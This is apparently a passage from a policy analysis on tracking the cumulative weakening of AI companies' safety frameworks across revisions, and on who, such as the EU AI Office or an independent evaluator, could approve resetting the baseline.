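A longer deadline and a weaker verifier have no common unit, so their effects can't be added the way an engineer adds doses in rem. The count in the constructed example hides this difficulty by treating all features as equal. It would miss a company that raised the trigger from 50% to 95% and changed nothing else, although that change might do more harm than the four weakenings combined.

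Zhu's method partly answers the objection. It treats a change as material if it affects any of six things: the scope of a commitment, its threshold, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "must" with "may", for instance, weakens the obligation. When several AI models applied the method separately, they largely agreed on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but agreed less on how clearly the company had announced the change. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so human readers might disagree more.

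The method shows the direction of a change but not its size, and the results depend on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu grouped the changes by section instead of by individual commitment, the share that companies had failed to identify fell from 64% to 49%. A cumulative threshold based on a simple count would have the same weakness, because a company could merge several commitments into one before weakening them.

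It may therefore be better for a reviewer to compare each feature's original and current wording and judge whether the combined result is acceptable, without calculating a total. A rule could name a few changes that always require a review, such as removing an outside verifier or adding an exception based on competitors' conduct. Nuclear rules do something similar for the design limits of physical barriers. Adapting that approach to AI frameworks is also an inference, and people would disagree about which changes belong on the list.

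An outside limit avoids the problem of wording if someone can estimate the risk. Risk estimates are currently much less certain for AI than for a reactor. The EU Code accepts a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate, and a series of revisions could raise the risk substantially without changing the rating.

### Who can authorise a reset

Someone must be able to reset a cumulative count. Without a reset, once a framework has crossed the threshold, even a trivial further weakening requires a review.

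Few AI companies have anyone suitable, even internally. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a chief risk officer. An internal auditor could check that a comparison was accurate but could not give the independent approval that a reset requires.

The EU's AI Office is the most plausible candidate among existing regulators. It receives unredacted updates from companies that follow the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls began in August 2026. The AI Office could compare each new framework with the oldest version it holds. Zhu notes that it already has the documents needed to measure how much companies leave out of their accounts.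 But the Code has no step at which the AI Office approves a revised framework, so a lack of objection should not count as a full review.

One way around this would be to let a company revise its framework on its own authority, as it does now, but require an outside reviewer's approval before later changes could be measured from the new version. If the reviewer refused, the revision would still take effect, but the company would have to keep publishing the comparison with the original. No source proposes this arrangement. Though much weaker than FDA clearance, it would stop a company from resetting the baseline just by publishing a new version.

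Finding an impartial reviewer would be difficult. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Karnofsky reports that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do such reviews. He also expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on a particular company. A reviewer chosen and paid by the developer would have a reason to accept each new version, and revisions would then no longer be judged against the original commitment, even though an outsider had approved them.
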